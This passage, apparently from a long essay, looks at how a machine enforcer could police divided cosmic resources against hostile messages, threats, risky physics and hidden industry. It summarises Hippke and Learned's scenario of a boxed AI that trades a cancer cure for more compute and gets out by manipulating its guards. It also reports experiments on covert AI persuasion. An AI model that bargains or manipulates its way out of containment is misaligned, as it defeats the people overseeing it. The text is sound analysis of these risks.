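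The enforcer is an exception, because error correction is supposed to keep its software unchanged for millions of years. Every holder would probably have inspected that software before signing, and one exploit might work on every copy. The enforcer should therefore accept only short, signed messages in a fixed format.

A commenter on the Centauri Dreams post distinguishes a virus from a *Trojan horse*. A virus has to exploit a flaw in a particular kind of machine, so if a signal infected a computer on Earth, that would be strong evidence that the signal came from Earth. The sender of a Trojan horse doesn't need to know anything about the receiver's machines, because the message describes a computer from scratch and supplies a program for it. That program is too vast or alien for anyone to make safe. The commenter expects well-meaning senders to understand this problem and keep their messages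 fairly simple.

### Can anyone certify a message as safe?

In *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, Hippke and Learned (2018) argue that nobody can certify a complex message as safe. They begin with messages that don't need a computer, such as a black-and-white picture sent as a string of bits. The string's length is a product of prime numbers, which hints at the picture's width and height. Someone can print the picture on paper, and any harm then comes from its meaning.

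Reading a longer, more complex message in practice means running the sender's code. The sender may compress the message to save time, and the receiver then has to run a decompression program with billions of steps, too many to carry out by hand. Even TeX, a system for typesetting equations, is a complete programming language.

Hippke and Learned next imagine that a government runs the code on an isolated computer on the Moon, with remote-controlled fusion bombs ready to destroy it. The code turns out to be an AI that can answer questions. Running it is pointless unless somebody talks to it, and it might offer a cure for cancer in return for 10% more computing power. If the cure consists of blueprints for tiny robots, somebody must decide whether to build machines that nobody understands. A guard may have a daughter dying of cancer, or the secret may leak and a public movement may demand the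 AI's release. Hippke and Learned conclude that the AI will eventually get out, because the chance of escape is above zero in any period.

That last step follows only if the risk doesn't keep shrinking. At a steady 0.1% a year, the AI has a 63% chance of escaping within 1,000 years. But if better procedures halved the risk every year, the total over all time would be only about 0.2%, and if the keepers destroyed the computer after one year, the total would be 0.1%.

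Hippke and Learned are right that we cannot, in general, be certain a program is safe. By a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953, no procedure can determine for every possible program whether what it computes has a given property. A sender could make one program easier to trust by attaching a mathematical proof that, for example, it never touches memory outside its own area. Such a proof would protect the computer, but it would not prevent the program from manipulating the guard whose daughter is dying.

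Hippke and Learned still consider the risk very small and the potential benefit very large, so they strongly encourage people to read an incoming message. For humanity's own transmissions, they recommend plain text, images and music in simple formats, and no code. A division could adopt the same rule and require advance consent for anything a machine has to run.

Plain text can still contain a dangerous design. With the transmitter described above and perfect aim, sending a trillion-bit blueprint for a self-replicating probe to Andromeda would take half a kilowatt-hour, and no enforcer would travel with it. A receiver who knowingly builds the probe should be held responsible, like anyone else who deliberately multiplies a replicator, but if the sender described it as a power station, the responsibility should fall on the sender. If a factory automatically builds whatever it receives, the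 enforcer at the source should treat sending it the blueprint as launching a probe.

### Refusing to listen

A holder could destroy every complex message unread, which by Hippke and Learned's argument is the only choice for anyone who won't accept any risk. This might work if the message arrives once, at one station, and the staff follow orders. Hippke and Learned point out that if the signal keeps coming and amateurs can pick it up, nobody can contain it. Suppose a galaxy has a million settlements, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per century that somebody there runs the program. The chance that it runs somewhere in the first century is 63%.

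SETI researchers' own rules favour sharing data. Their declaration of principles says recordings of a signal should be available to the scientific community. A newer draft, which Supercluster quotes, calls for safe handling of the data but also for archiving all of it as far as practicable.

Refusing to listen also burdens the holder. It needs telescopes to watch for incoming probes, and a warning sent at launch may be the only notice it gets. Any instrument that records the sky also records whatever a sender has encoded in its light. The holder could forbid its citizens to run programs that come from outside, but it would then have to police every computer in its share because of something a neighbour did. Refusal is a sensible precaution, especially for a small holder, but the option to refuse shouldn't excuse the sender.

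Some holders would want to shut out information for other reasons. In one imagined division, the shares form shells around Earth, with familiar human lives at the centre and stranger ones farther out. *Firewalls* keep information from flowing inwards, so people near the centre don't know that the outer shells exist. This seems to treat them unjustly, since their lives would be worse by most standards of welfare than those farther out. The scheme would therefore move people outwards when they die, if they would endorse this on reflection. To keep the secret, the builders would also have to fake the view of the sky, because anyone at the centre with a good infrared telescope could otherwise detect the outer shells' waste heat.

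### Open and covert persuasion

A message that contains no code can still change what people want. If a holder persuades its neighbour's citizens to hand over their stars, it gains as much as it would by invading, but the citizens may simply have heard a good argument. Two experiments from 2026 show how hard it would be to distinguish manipulation from good argument by measuring a message's effects.

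Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The strongest human group in the first experiment was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points compared with a non-political chat, and the AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Letting the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place didn't significantly improve their results.

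The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from 37 to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were barely more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of the claims were false. In the fourth experiment, the AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did. The effects on opinion fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

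In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion that people weren't meant to notice. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot built for the experiment. After four ordinary weeks, one group's chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Everyone else kept the unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end. The covert campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the shifts would have been about 1 percentage point for the covert campaign, which could have been chance, and about 21 for the open conversation.

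Part of the explanation is that many people never encountered the covert message. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot, but 40% of the group still never saw it. Exposure can't be the whole explanation, though, because people whose habits led to more than twice as many persuasive conversations were no more persuaded than the rest.

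A rule against covert persuasion would have stopped the weaker method here and allowed the stronger one, even though secrecy seems like a natural sign of an attack. A rule against large effects would have banned the open conversation, in which people could see what the chatbot was doing. A rule against false claims would need a fact-checker that every holder trusted, because readers can't reliably spot falsehoods.

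The effects are also hard to measure. Velez and colleagues needed about 2,500 people and a randomly chosen comparison group to detect the covert campaign's influence. An enforcer would have no untouched copy of Andromeda for comparison, so it couldn't tell how much of a change in opinion there a neighbour had caused. It could more easily examine what the neighbour sent. Velez and colleagues note that covert persuasion has to show up in what a chatbot tells people, where independent auditors can find it. An audit would reveal which view the sender was promoting, but the enforcer would still have to decide whether promoting it was wrong.

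Neither experiment sets an upper limit on persuasion. Velez and colleagues deliberately kept their chatbot restrained and didn't train it to persuade, and the participants knew they were in a study. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) raises the more extreme possibility that merely considering some ideas makes a person very likely to adopt them, and perhaps unable to give them up. Nobody knows whether such ideas exist. If they do, an enforcer that reads a message to judge it might adopt the idea itself.

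### Rules that ignore the content

Drafters can avoid judging what messages say by regulating only how they are sent. The simplest such rule limits transmission power, but it prevents little besides jamming. Limits on speed look more promising because slowing the AI down removed its advantage over the debaters, though a sender could still deliver as many claims by taking longer.

Distance already slows conversation far more than any rule would. A persuader in the Milky Way can only send Andromeda a monologue, unless the message includes a program that can talk. Requiring consent for programs therefore also restricts conversation, the most effective known method of persuasion.

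Besides protecting computers, *quarantine* can help a holder test how a message affects its readers. The holder could release the message in a few isolated settlements first and compare them with others that haven't seen it. This would give the holder the comparison group that the enforcer lacks. The test would detect a message that quickly drives its readers mad, but not one whose effects take a thousand years to appear, and it would be an experiment on the holder's own people.

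A *right not to receive* lets the recipient decide what to refuse. In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders stop a company's mail by declaring it sexually provocative. Householders didn't have to justify the declaration, so officials didn't have to judge the mail. The Court accepted that someone could use the law even against a dry goods catalogue.

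Notice of a refusal would travel slowly in space, so messages from the Milky Way would keep arriving for five million years after someone in Andromeda refused them. It would be better to prohibit signals by default. Each holder would list in the original agreement the channels and formats it accepts, and any other signal aimed at its share would count as encroachment. The rule has to be limited to aimed signals because a broadcast meant for one holder also passes through the shares of others. If a holder decides for everyone in its share, its refusal also binds citizens who would have liked to listen, as a firewall does.

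### Rules that judge the content

Even with all these rules, a holder could send lies and dangerous ideas in plain text on an agreed channel. The drafters could also tell the enforcer to stop illegitimate influence. In a comment on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, one reader worried that the United States or China might use a superintelligence to disrupt the other's culture, with extremely bad results. The reader thought the watchman could prevent this, but that the line between legitimate and illegitimate influence is more ambiguous than the lines its other duties require. Drawing this line slightly wrong might also carry a greater risk of locking in a mistake.

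American postal history supports this worry. In 1835, abolitionists mailed large numbers of pamphlets to the South. A mob in Charleston burned some of them, and President Andrew Jackson asked Congress to ban such "incendiary" publications from the southern mail. Slaveholders saw the pamphlets as an attack on their property and safety. Congress didn't pass the ban, but an enforcer still using a definition of hostile influence from that year might suppress abolitionist mail today.

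Rules about content should be few and easy for a machine to check. A rule against unrequested programs meets this standard if the agreement lists the permitted formats. A rule against forgery, such as faking a message from the enforcer or the receiver's own government, also meets it, because a digital signature can verify who sent a message. The enforcer would have to allow most manipulation, which is a real loss, but that seems less dangerous than letting it decide which opinions may cross a border for the next million years.

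### A threat to act at home

A threat can do harm even when it is true and the receiver fully understands it. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman proposes that the watchman prevent extortion during negotiations. For example, Neyman says the United States shouldn't be able to threaten to draw a lot of pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. The drawings would be made in America and would take nothing from anyone else. Similarly, a holder of cosmic resources could threaten to do something hateful to another holder entirely within its own share, so that only the message crossed the border.

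Forethought explains why such threats matter so much. Suppose Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't care at all. Alice can threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been there. Trade has the opposite effect, since Alice and Bob would each agree to a trade only if they preferred the result.

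Even a few executed threats could outweigh everything the holders gain from trade. On some moral views, bad things count for much more than good ones, and some bad things may also take fewer resources to produce than the good things needed to offset them. If a unit of resources spent on something bad does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent well does good, then spending 1% of all resources on executed threats cancels the value of the other 99%. Threats can also do damage when nobody carries them out, because holders with moral objections to making threats may lose most of their resources to holders without such objections.

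An enforcer could make this problem worse. Once the victim has refused, carrying out a threat leaves the threatener worse off, so the victim may doubt it. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* notes that groups might overcome this by modifying themselves or making binding commitments. If the enforcer upholds contracts, Alice could sign one with a third party that makes her forfeit a galaxy unless she punishes Bob for refusing, and her threat would become credible. At the very least, the enforcer should refuse to uphold such contracts.

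Refusing to listen might help more against threats than against other hostile messages, because nobody gains by threatening someone known not to listen. But a threatener that committed itself before learning of the refusal might still carry out the threat, and the victim would hate the result whether or not it had read the message. A threat may not even need a message if Bob can predict, without being told, that Alice will mistreat animals unless he pays.

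### Threat, offer or warning?

To ban threats, the enforcer has to distinguish them from offers and warnings. Forethought's example suggests one test: whether B, however it responds, ends up worse off than if A had never existed. Another is whether A would carry out the act only to gain leverage over B. A third is whether the division already forbids the act. The table applies each test to six cases, and "yes" means that the message counts as a threat under that test.

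| What A tells B | Worse for B than if A had never existed | Only for leverage | Already forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A offers gas in exchange for a star | No | No | No |
| A will build something B hates unless B pays, and has no other reason to build it | Yes | Yes | No |
| A will build something B hates unless B pays, and had planned to build it anyway | Yes | No | No |
| A will seize B's stars unless B pays | Yes | No, if A wants the stars | Yes |
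| A will destroy any probe of B's that mines A's asteroid | Yes, because otherwise B could have had the asteroid | No, A is protecting the asteroid | No |
| A reports that a star near B is about to explode | No | No | No |

The test of A's existence is too broad, since it counts self-defence as a threat. The test of what the division forbids is the easiest to apply, but it doesn't cover hateful acts at home. Asking whether A acts only for leverage correctly separates the second case from the third, but the answer depends on A's motives, which an enforcer can't observe. A could also modify itself until it sincerely wanted to build the thing that B hates.

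Nozick discusses almost the same problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. If your neighbour plans to put up an ugly building, you can reasonably pay them not to. But if they made the plan solely to get you to pay for its cancellation, you are paying to remove a threat that exists only because you can pay. Nozick's solution for blackmail is to limit the price. An author who discovers your secret while researching a book may charge you for the royalties they would lose by leaving it out, but no more, even if you would pay more to keep it quiet.

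An enforcer could similarly limit what A receives for restraint, without reading anyone's mind. It would let A receive only as much matter and energy as A's restraint made unusable. If A can still use its stars for something else, that amount is close to zero, so A would gain almost nothing by making a threat.

But the same rule would block some good trades. Forethought's examples of moral trade include paying to set a caged bird free and buying a plot of the Amazon to save it from being cleared. Both are payments for restraint, and both could turn into extortion, for example if people started catching birds to sell their freedom. Under the price limit, a holder that sincerely wanted to build the hated thing would be offered too little and would go ahead. That may be acceptable, since Forethought argues for trying hard to prevent threats even if doing so means giving up other things of value.

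Forethought doubts that all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable. A holder that cares little about what happens in other galaxies has little to fear from threats and a lot to gain by making them. It could demand a larger share in return for agreeing not to make threats, and that demand would be hard to distinguish from a threat.

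## Acts that only risk a crossing

A holder who builds a giant particle accelerator inside their own share sends nothing into anyone else's. But if an experiment goes badly, it might destroy every share that light from it can reach, along with the enforcers. Waiting for something to cross a border is useless here, so the drafters have to decide whether an act that risks harming others can be encroachment even if it has harmed no one.

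### Trains and Russian roulette

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asks how small a chance of violating someone's rights is itself a violation. Almost everything people do puts somebody at some risk, so not every chance can count. Running trains may endanger a passer-by as much as forcing that person to play Russian roulette with enough empty chambers. People allow the trains and forbid the game because trains are useful. An enforcer can't use this reasoning without judging which holders' activities are worthwhile.

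Nozick also considers multiplying the probability of a harm by its size and forbidding any act that scores above a fixed value. The obvious value is the harm done by the smallest violation, but there is no smallest violation if stealing even a penny or a pin violates someone's rights. Even if there were one, the rule would be extremely strict. An asteroid one kilometre wide has about 1/10²⁹ of the mass of the Milky Way's stars. If taking that asteroid counts as encroachment, the rule also forbids any act with more than one chance in 10²⁹ of destroying the galaxy.

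Society could forbid a risky act, allow it if the risk-taker compensates anyone harmed, or allow it if the risk-taker compensates everyone put at risk. Paying only the victims is much cheaper to administer, but it fails when the victims die. As a partial remedy, Nozick suggests that people could sell the right to any payment due on their death to a company that buys many such rights, then spend the money while they are alive. This remedy would fail in a disaster that destroyed a galaxy, because the company and whoever owed it the money would be destroyed too.

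Paying everyone in advance works even if a risk leaves no survivors, but Nozick thinks pricing every risk would be enormously cumbersome. He mentions a simpler idea from the legal scholar Charles Fried, in which people let each other impose normal risks in exchange for the same freedom. The founders of a division could do this by giving each holder an equal risk allowance. Whether this is a good idea depends on how many holders there are and what could go wrong.

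Some libertarians reject the whole approach. Rothbard warned that once people may use force against "risky" activities, there is virtually no limit to what they can justify. *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* defends a version of this view, in which people may use force only against an aggressive action, such as an armed robber entering a house. It admits in a footnote that this wouldn't obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous science experiments. A careless physicist isn't aggressive in any ordinary sense, so the test wouldn't allow anyone to use force to stop the accelerator.

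### Disasters that spread

JordanStone's guess about self-replicating machines belongs to a list of ten dangers that might end a galactic civilisation. These are the figures for the three that matter most to a drafter:

| Danger | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it would end a galactic civilisation if it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% |
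| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |

JordanStone also assumes the list contains fewer than half of the real dangers and compares writing it to asking an ancient Roman how artificial intelligence could bring down a modern society.

*Strange matter* is a hypothetical form of matter that contains many strange quarks, a kind of particle that ordinary atoms lack. If it were more stable than ordinary matter, a small lump of it, called a *strangelet*, might convert whatever it touched. The question became practical when a collider called RHIC, in New York state, was about to start smashing gold nuclei together. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, identified four conditions for a disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable without outside pressure, very small lumps would have to last long enough to do damage, a collision would have to produce one,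 and it would have to have a negative charge. (A positive lump would repel the nuclei around it.)

They considered all of these unlikely. They also noted that fast iron nuclei from space have hit iron on the Moon about 10²⁸ times in five billion years without turning the Moon into strange matter. But they conceded that this evidence fails if strangelets form only in collisions between gold nuclei, at RHIC's energies or higher, and come out at rest. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* acknowledges a similar gap in its own argument. If strange matter were stable only in lumps lighter than the Earth, every star could have a core of it that would be hard to detect.

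### A bubble without warning

Physical fields fill even empty space, and they settle into the lowest-energy state they can easily reach. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* compares such a field to a boulder in a valley, with a deeper valley beyond the next hill. If a lower-energy state exists, our empty space is a *false vacuum*. Quantum mechanics then allows *vacuum decay*, in which a small region jumps to the lower state without going over the hill.

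*Destroying the universe* explains what happens next by comparison with a fizzy drink. A bubble gains energy in proportion to its volume but uses energy to form its surface, so small bubbles collapse and those above a critical size grow. A large enough bubble of true vacuum would expand at nearly the speed of light, and chemistry would be impossible inside it. Any radiation from the bubble would arrive only just before the bubble did, so an enforcer would have almost no warning, and it could not stop the bubble or tell anyone about it.

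Jordan Stone, Saleh and colleagues contacted 105 physicists for their survey *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025) and received 20 answers. On average, the respondents gave a 45.6% chance that we live in a false vacuum. The Standard Model, the current theory of particles, predicts that we do if it holds at energies far beyond those reached in any experiment, and the respondents disagreed mainly about whether it does.

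The survey also asked whether arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger false vacuum decay. Eleven respondents answered 0%, some because they thought the hot early universe would already have triggered it. Five answered 90% or more, because they thought a sufficiently advanced civilisation could do anything that physics allows. This split is more informative than the average. Stone and colleagues report an average of 18.8%, although five answers of at least 90% would alone bring it to at least 22.5%.

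### Possible, but perhaps not triggerable

Commenting on JordanStone's list, Lukas Finnveden pointed out that the list's 50% figure for vacuum decay was the chance that decay is possible, not that anyone could cause it. JordanStone replied that arbitrarily advanced technology can bring about anything the laws of physics permit. Finnveden gave the counterexample of a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, which physicists can describe but probably nobody could ever make, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms.

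Finnveden is right about the principle, and Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, shows how it might apply here. On current best estimates, triggering decay takes about 1,000 overlapping Higgs bosons (the particles of the field that gives other particles their mass) in a region about three billion times smaller than a proton. The energy required is only about 500 joules, enough to lift a 50-kilogram person one metre. But a collision between a few particles almost never produces this arrangement, however energetic the collision, and heat doesn't help much either.

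Strumia speculates about a future collider that sends the right wave of Higgs bosons inwards, and about controlling the bubble to extract energy from it, which might give somebody a reason to try. *Destroying the universe* considers the wave almost impossible to engineer, but after allowing for tiny black holes and unknown physics of gravity, it puts the chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger decay at about 25%. That figure is a guess, but a drafter would need strong evidence to treat the chance as zero.

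For other dangers, Finnveden is more optimistic. An advanced civilisation could probably detect hostile replicators and destroy them before they had built up enough force. Defenders may also have a general advantage over long distances, because an attacker has to concentrate energy on a small target and the target can move unpredictably. Suppose someone 4.2 light-years away aims the 1,000-kilometre-wide laser beam described earlier at a space station. In the 8.4 years that light takes to go there and back, a station accelerating at a ten-millionth of Earth's gravity could move 35 million kilometres from where the attacker expected it. (A planet can't dodge like this.)

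JordanStone first argued that attackers would eventually win, because a probe could study the defences and redesign itself. In the follow-up, *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026), JordanStone instead expects fundamental physics to favour defence, and calls replicators potentially easy to defend against unless they can grow in uninhabited space. JordanStone now gives a 20% to 70% chance, "depending on the day", that dangers able to destroy a galactic civilisation are real. However, defence does nothing against vacuum decay, so a rule about acts that only risk a crossing matters most there.

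### One chance in 10²²

In another comment on JordanStone's post, Toby Ord observed that settling more systems protects a civilisation from local disasters but raises the chance of a disaster that nobody can defend against. In his toy model, each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everything. The civilisation is safest with about six planets. With a million, it has a 63% chance of being destroyed each century.

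Now suppose that people live in 10¹¹ star systems for 10⁹ years. If each system has a chance *p* per year of starting a disaster that destroys everyone, the expected number of disasters is

10¹¹ × 10⁹ × *p* = 10²⁰ × *p*

This stays below 0.01 only if *p* is below 10⁻²². Each system's total chance of a disaster over the billion years would then be at most one in 10 trillion. If *p* were 10⁻²⁰ instead, the expected number of disasters would be one. The chance of at least one would be 63% if the systems were independent, meaning that knowing what happened in one would not change the odds for the others.

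The risks in different systems probably wouldn't be independent. JordanStone notes that if the same program ran every system, they would all do roughly the same thing, and the chance of a disaster would be close to either zero or one. The systems also share the same physics. Suppose there is a 75% chance that nobody can trigger vacuum decay anywhere, and that otherwise *p* is 10⁻²⁰. The chance of disaster would then be about 16%, compared with 22% for independent systems with the same average risk. So assuming independence is cautious if the average is right. But a design flaw shared by every enforcer could raise *p* everywhere at once.

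Nobody could verify such a figure by testing it. To show with 95% confidence that *p* is below 10⁻²², an observer would have to watch 3 × 10²² system-years pass without a disaster. That is 300 times the total the limit is meant to protect, and a disaster would kill the observers. Ord points out that only the actual probability has to be this low, and people don't need to be equally confident that it is. Still, their confidence has to come from theory or from what has already happened in nature.

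Natural collisions provided very good evidence that RHIC would not trigger vacuum decay. Jaffe and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had taken place where a resulting bubble would already have reached us. The collider would add about 2 × 10¹¹, so they put the chance that it would trigger vacuum decay below 2 × 10⁻³⁶. This kind of evidence covers only acts that resemble natural ones, and according to Strumia, collisions of many high-energy particles at once have never happened in nature. The evidence is also weaker because nobody could have survived to record a bubble that reached them. The Moon's survival is better evidence about strange matter, because people on Earth might have lived to see the Moon converted.

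### A list, a cap or a proof of safety

The simplest rule would be a list of banned experiments, such as sending converging waves of Higgs bosons into a tiny region. It would stop very little innocent research but permit any experiment whose danger nobody had discovered. Forethought's updates to the nightwatchmen could add new dangers to the list, but only after a long delay, and someone who discovered one by accident wouldn't survive to report it. Anyone who wanted to cause a disaster could also use a public list as instructions.

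A second approach is to cap physical conditions, whatever the experiment is for. Total energy would be the wrong quantity to limit because, as Jaffe and colleagues remark, by that measure hitting a fastball would be more dangerous than any accelerator experiment. In the 2026 post, JordanStone suggests limiting how many resources each party may own, so that nobody has enough energy to cause a disaster. But Strumia's bubble takes only 500 joules, so such a limit would help only if the equipment had to be enormous. It might have to be, since *Destroying the universe* estimates that one of the accelerators would be about 25 times the distance from the Earth to the Moon in length.

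Energy density is a better quantity to cap. Strumia's bubble would have more than 10⁴⁰ times the energy density of a neutron star's core, so the cap could permit practically all industry. If the drafters based it on conditions that nature has often produced, an undiscovered danger below the cap would probably have appeared already, unless it depended on something the cap didn't cover. Collisions at RHIC, for example, were new because of the number of quarks colliding at once, not the energy of each. The cap would therefore also have to cover the number of particles and the volume, and even then it would permit a self-replicating machine.

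The third option is a duty to prove an act safe before doing it. In principle this covers undiscovered dangers, because any act not proved safe stays forbidden. But nobody can rule out a mechanism that hasn't been imagined. Jaffe and colleagues say that no limit on the risk is possible if one allows "arbitrarily poor physics assumptions", and they assume that the laws of physics don't change abruptly just beyond familiar conditions. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, points out that Jaffe and colleagues also declined to decide what level of risk would be acceptable. A machine would need both an acceptable level of risk and a rule for deciding which assumptions are reasonable.

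| Rule | A danger that is already known | A danger nobody has discovered | Harmless acts it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of banned experiments | Stops it if the description is exact | Allows it until an update arrives | Few |
| Cap on physical conditions | Stops it if it needs extreme conditions | Stops it above the cap; relies on nature's record below | Research under extreme conditions |
| Duty to prove safety | Stops it | Stops it if the standard of proof is strict | Almost everything new, if the standard is strict |

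The best draft would probably combine the list and the cap. Below the cap, holders could do anything not on the list, which would cover replicators and other dangers that don't need extreme conditions. Above the cap, they would have to prove an act safe, which in practice would usually mean a ban. A holder whose main interest was physics would lose the most. Nozick argues that people who gain security from a ban should compensate those it disadvantages, but not someone it stops from playing Russian roulette on others. The founders could compensate disadvantaged holders with extra stars during the original bargain.

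### Preparing for an attack

Nozick distinguishes taking a risk from preparing to do wrong. If a country spins a roulette wheel that has a 2.5% chance of inflicting the damage of war on its neighbour, the neighbour may act in self-defence, because the damage could follow without any further decision. But the neighbour may not attack a country merely for getting stronger, even if the chance of a later war is the same, because that country would still have to decide to attack. By this reasoning, the enforcer may stop a dangerous experiment, but not the construction of a launcher or a large laser that its owner might never misuse.

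If the enforcer waits for the owner to decide, it may by then be too weak to act. Nozick considers this objection and still thinks it is not absurd to require the threatened side to wait, but that seems too optimistic for an enforcer that no one can rescue for millions of years. Automation also blurs the distinction. If a factory will launch probes as soon as it reaches a certain size, somebody has already made the decision. Nozick accepts that it may be legitimate to restrain people who are, in effect, mechanisms already set in motion.

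An enforcer could measure time more easily than intentions. Preparation could count as encroachment once the holder could complete a forbidden act faster than the enforcer could notice and stop it. Arms control already uses this idea. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to respond. A launcher that can fire within an hour would break the rule if the enforcer's nearest machine were a light-day away, but not if the enforcer controlled the launcher's power supply.

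*Hiding industry* should be a violation in itself, because the enforcer can't estimate these times for a factory it doesn't know about. Similarly, nuclear safeguards require countries without nuclear weapons to declare nuclear material even if they only use it in power stations. An enforcer could check whether the declared uses of energy add up to what a Dyson swarm collects. But even a check accurate to one part in a million could miss an industry using 20 million times as much power as humanity does today.

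*Weakening the enforcer*, for instance by blinding its sensors or altering its software, is the clearest case. A disabled enforcer can't investigate, even if the holder who disabled it sincerely believed it was malfunctioning. The drafters could list the enforcer's machinery as a share that all the holders own jointly, which would make an attack on it an ordinary crossing. A holder could also weaken the enforcer relative to itself by growing stronger than it, so the enforcer's own forces would have to grow along with local industry.

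### What the watching costs

All of this requires a lot of surveillance. Besides watching launches and industry, Forethought's nightwatchman would have to detect attempts to build superweapons, disable its monitoring or create a superintelligence that could interfere with it. Forethought concedes that this surveillance may in itself make the future worse for some people, because it conflicts with some ideas of freedom, self-determination and privacy. It also warns that a government could find political dissidents with technology designed to catch terrorists.

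Forethought defends the surveillance by arguing that it could be narrow and could end once galaxies had drifted out of contact. Most lives might come after that, in which case only a small fraction of people would ever live under it, though this does little to help those people. Keeping the surveillance narrow is also difficult when nobody knows every danger, because the enforcer can't tell in advance what it can safely ignore.

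In a 2026 post, JordanStone sees a "deep tension" between free will and an enforcer that monitors communications and can eliminate holders who expand too far. One alternative in the post is a monitoring system, built into every civilisation's infrastructure, that instantly deletes irrelevant data and alerts others instead of acting itself. This would protect privacy better, but someone nearby would still have to respond to the alert, and the deleted data might have helped expose a false alarm.

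How much privacy people lose depends largely on physics. If destroying a galaxy takes an accelerator millions of kilometres long, the enforcer can watch for one from outside without searching homes. If a workshop is enough, the enforcer has to look inside every building and probably every powerful computer. Forethought's proposal to delay until science is nearly complete would therefore also help protect privacy.

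Ord suggests that most settlements could be incapable of causing such disasters. Some people might live in low-tech societies, and others in virtual worlds from which they couldn't affect anything outside. The enforcer would then have to watch only the machinery around them. The founders could let every holder choose between keeping heavy industry and admitting inspectors, or giving up heavy industry and living unobserved. Holders who wanted both heavy industry and privacy would still lose something, but Forethought's case for surveillance is much stronger for them than for people who couldn't destroy a galaxy.

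## Deciding doubtful cases and testing the draft

Even an enforcer with good instruments will often be unsure what it has seen. Suppose the enforcer in Andromeda detects a brief flare beside an uninhabited star. The flare may come from a self-replicating probe braking to start mining, or from a ship that is entitled to pass through and is correcting its course. If the enforcer waits for better evidence, one probe may soon become thousands, but if it fires at once, it may destroy an innocent ship.

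### How sure the enforcer has to be

Let *p* be the probability that the flare is encroachment. Stopping an innocent traveller costs *C*₁, and ignoring a real violation costs *C*₂. If the enforcer intervenes, its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*₁, because it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*. If it holds back, its expected cost is *pC*₂. Intervening is better when (1 − *p*)*C*₁ is less than *pC*₂, which is the same as

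*p* > *C*₁ / (*C*₁ + *C*₂)

The 18th-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Taken literally, this makes *C*₁ ten times *C*₂, so a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. For replicators, *C*₂ is larger than *C*₁. If missing a replicator is 10,000 times as bad as destroying a harmless ship, the enforcer should act even when the probability of a replicator is as low as 0.01%, and nearly all the ships it destroys may be harmless.

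That is an unattractive policy, but it follows only if the enforcer must choose between destroying the ship and doing nothing. Usually it can also inspect the ship more closely, or hold it and release it later. The same formula then applies to each move to a stronger response, where *C*₁ is the extra loss to an innocent holder and *C*₂ is the extra loss that the stronger response prevents. The figures in the table are invented.

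| Response | Cost if the holder is innocent | Remaining loss if the holder is guilty | Use it when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Inspect the ship | 1 | 100,000 | About 1 in 900,000 |
| Hold the ship | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Destroy the colony's launchers | 1,000,000 | 0 | 99.9% |

Even a very faint suspicion justifies an inspection, partly because inspecting also changes *p*. Holding the ship requires real evidence, and the irreversible response requires near certainty.

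Because the holders have no common scale for these harms, the founders should bargain over the thresholds and write them down as percentages. A holder could then try to keep suspicion at 8%, just below the level at which the enforcer would detain the holder's ships. Random inspections would make that riskier.

### Why half the alarms could be false

Suppose one star system in a million commits a violation each year, and a detector catches every one but also raises a false alarm for one innocent system in a million each year. Across 10¹¹ systems, it raises about 100,000 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones a year, so even with a detector this accurate, any given alarm has only a 50% chance of being right.

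If holders commit fewer violations, a larger share of alarms will be false. With one violation per billion systems a year, there would be 100 true alarms among the same 100,000 false ones, and 99.9% of alarms would be wrong. Over a million years, innocent systems would set off an average of one alarm each, and 63% would set off at least one. An enforcer that destroyed a system's launchers at every alarm would by then have done so to most of the innocent systems in the galaxy.

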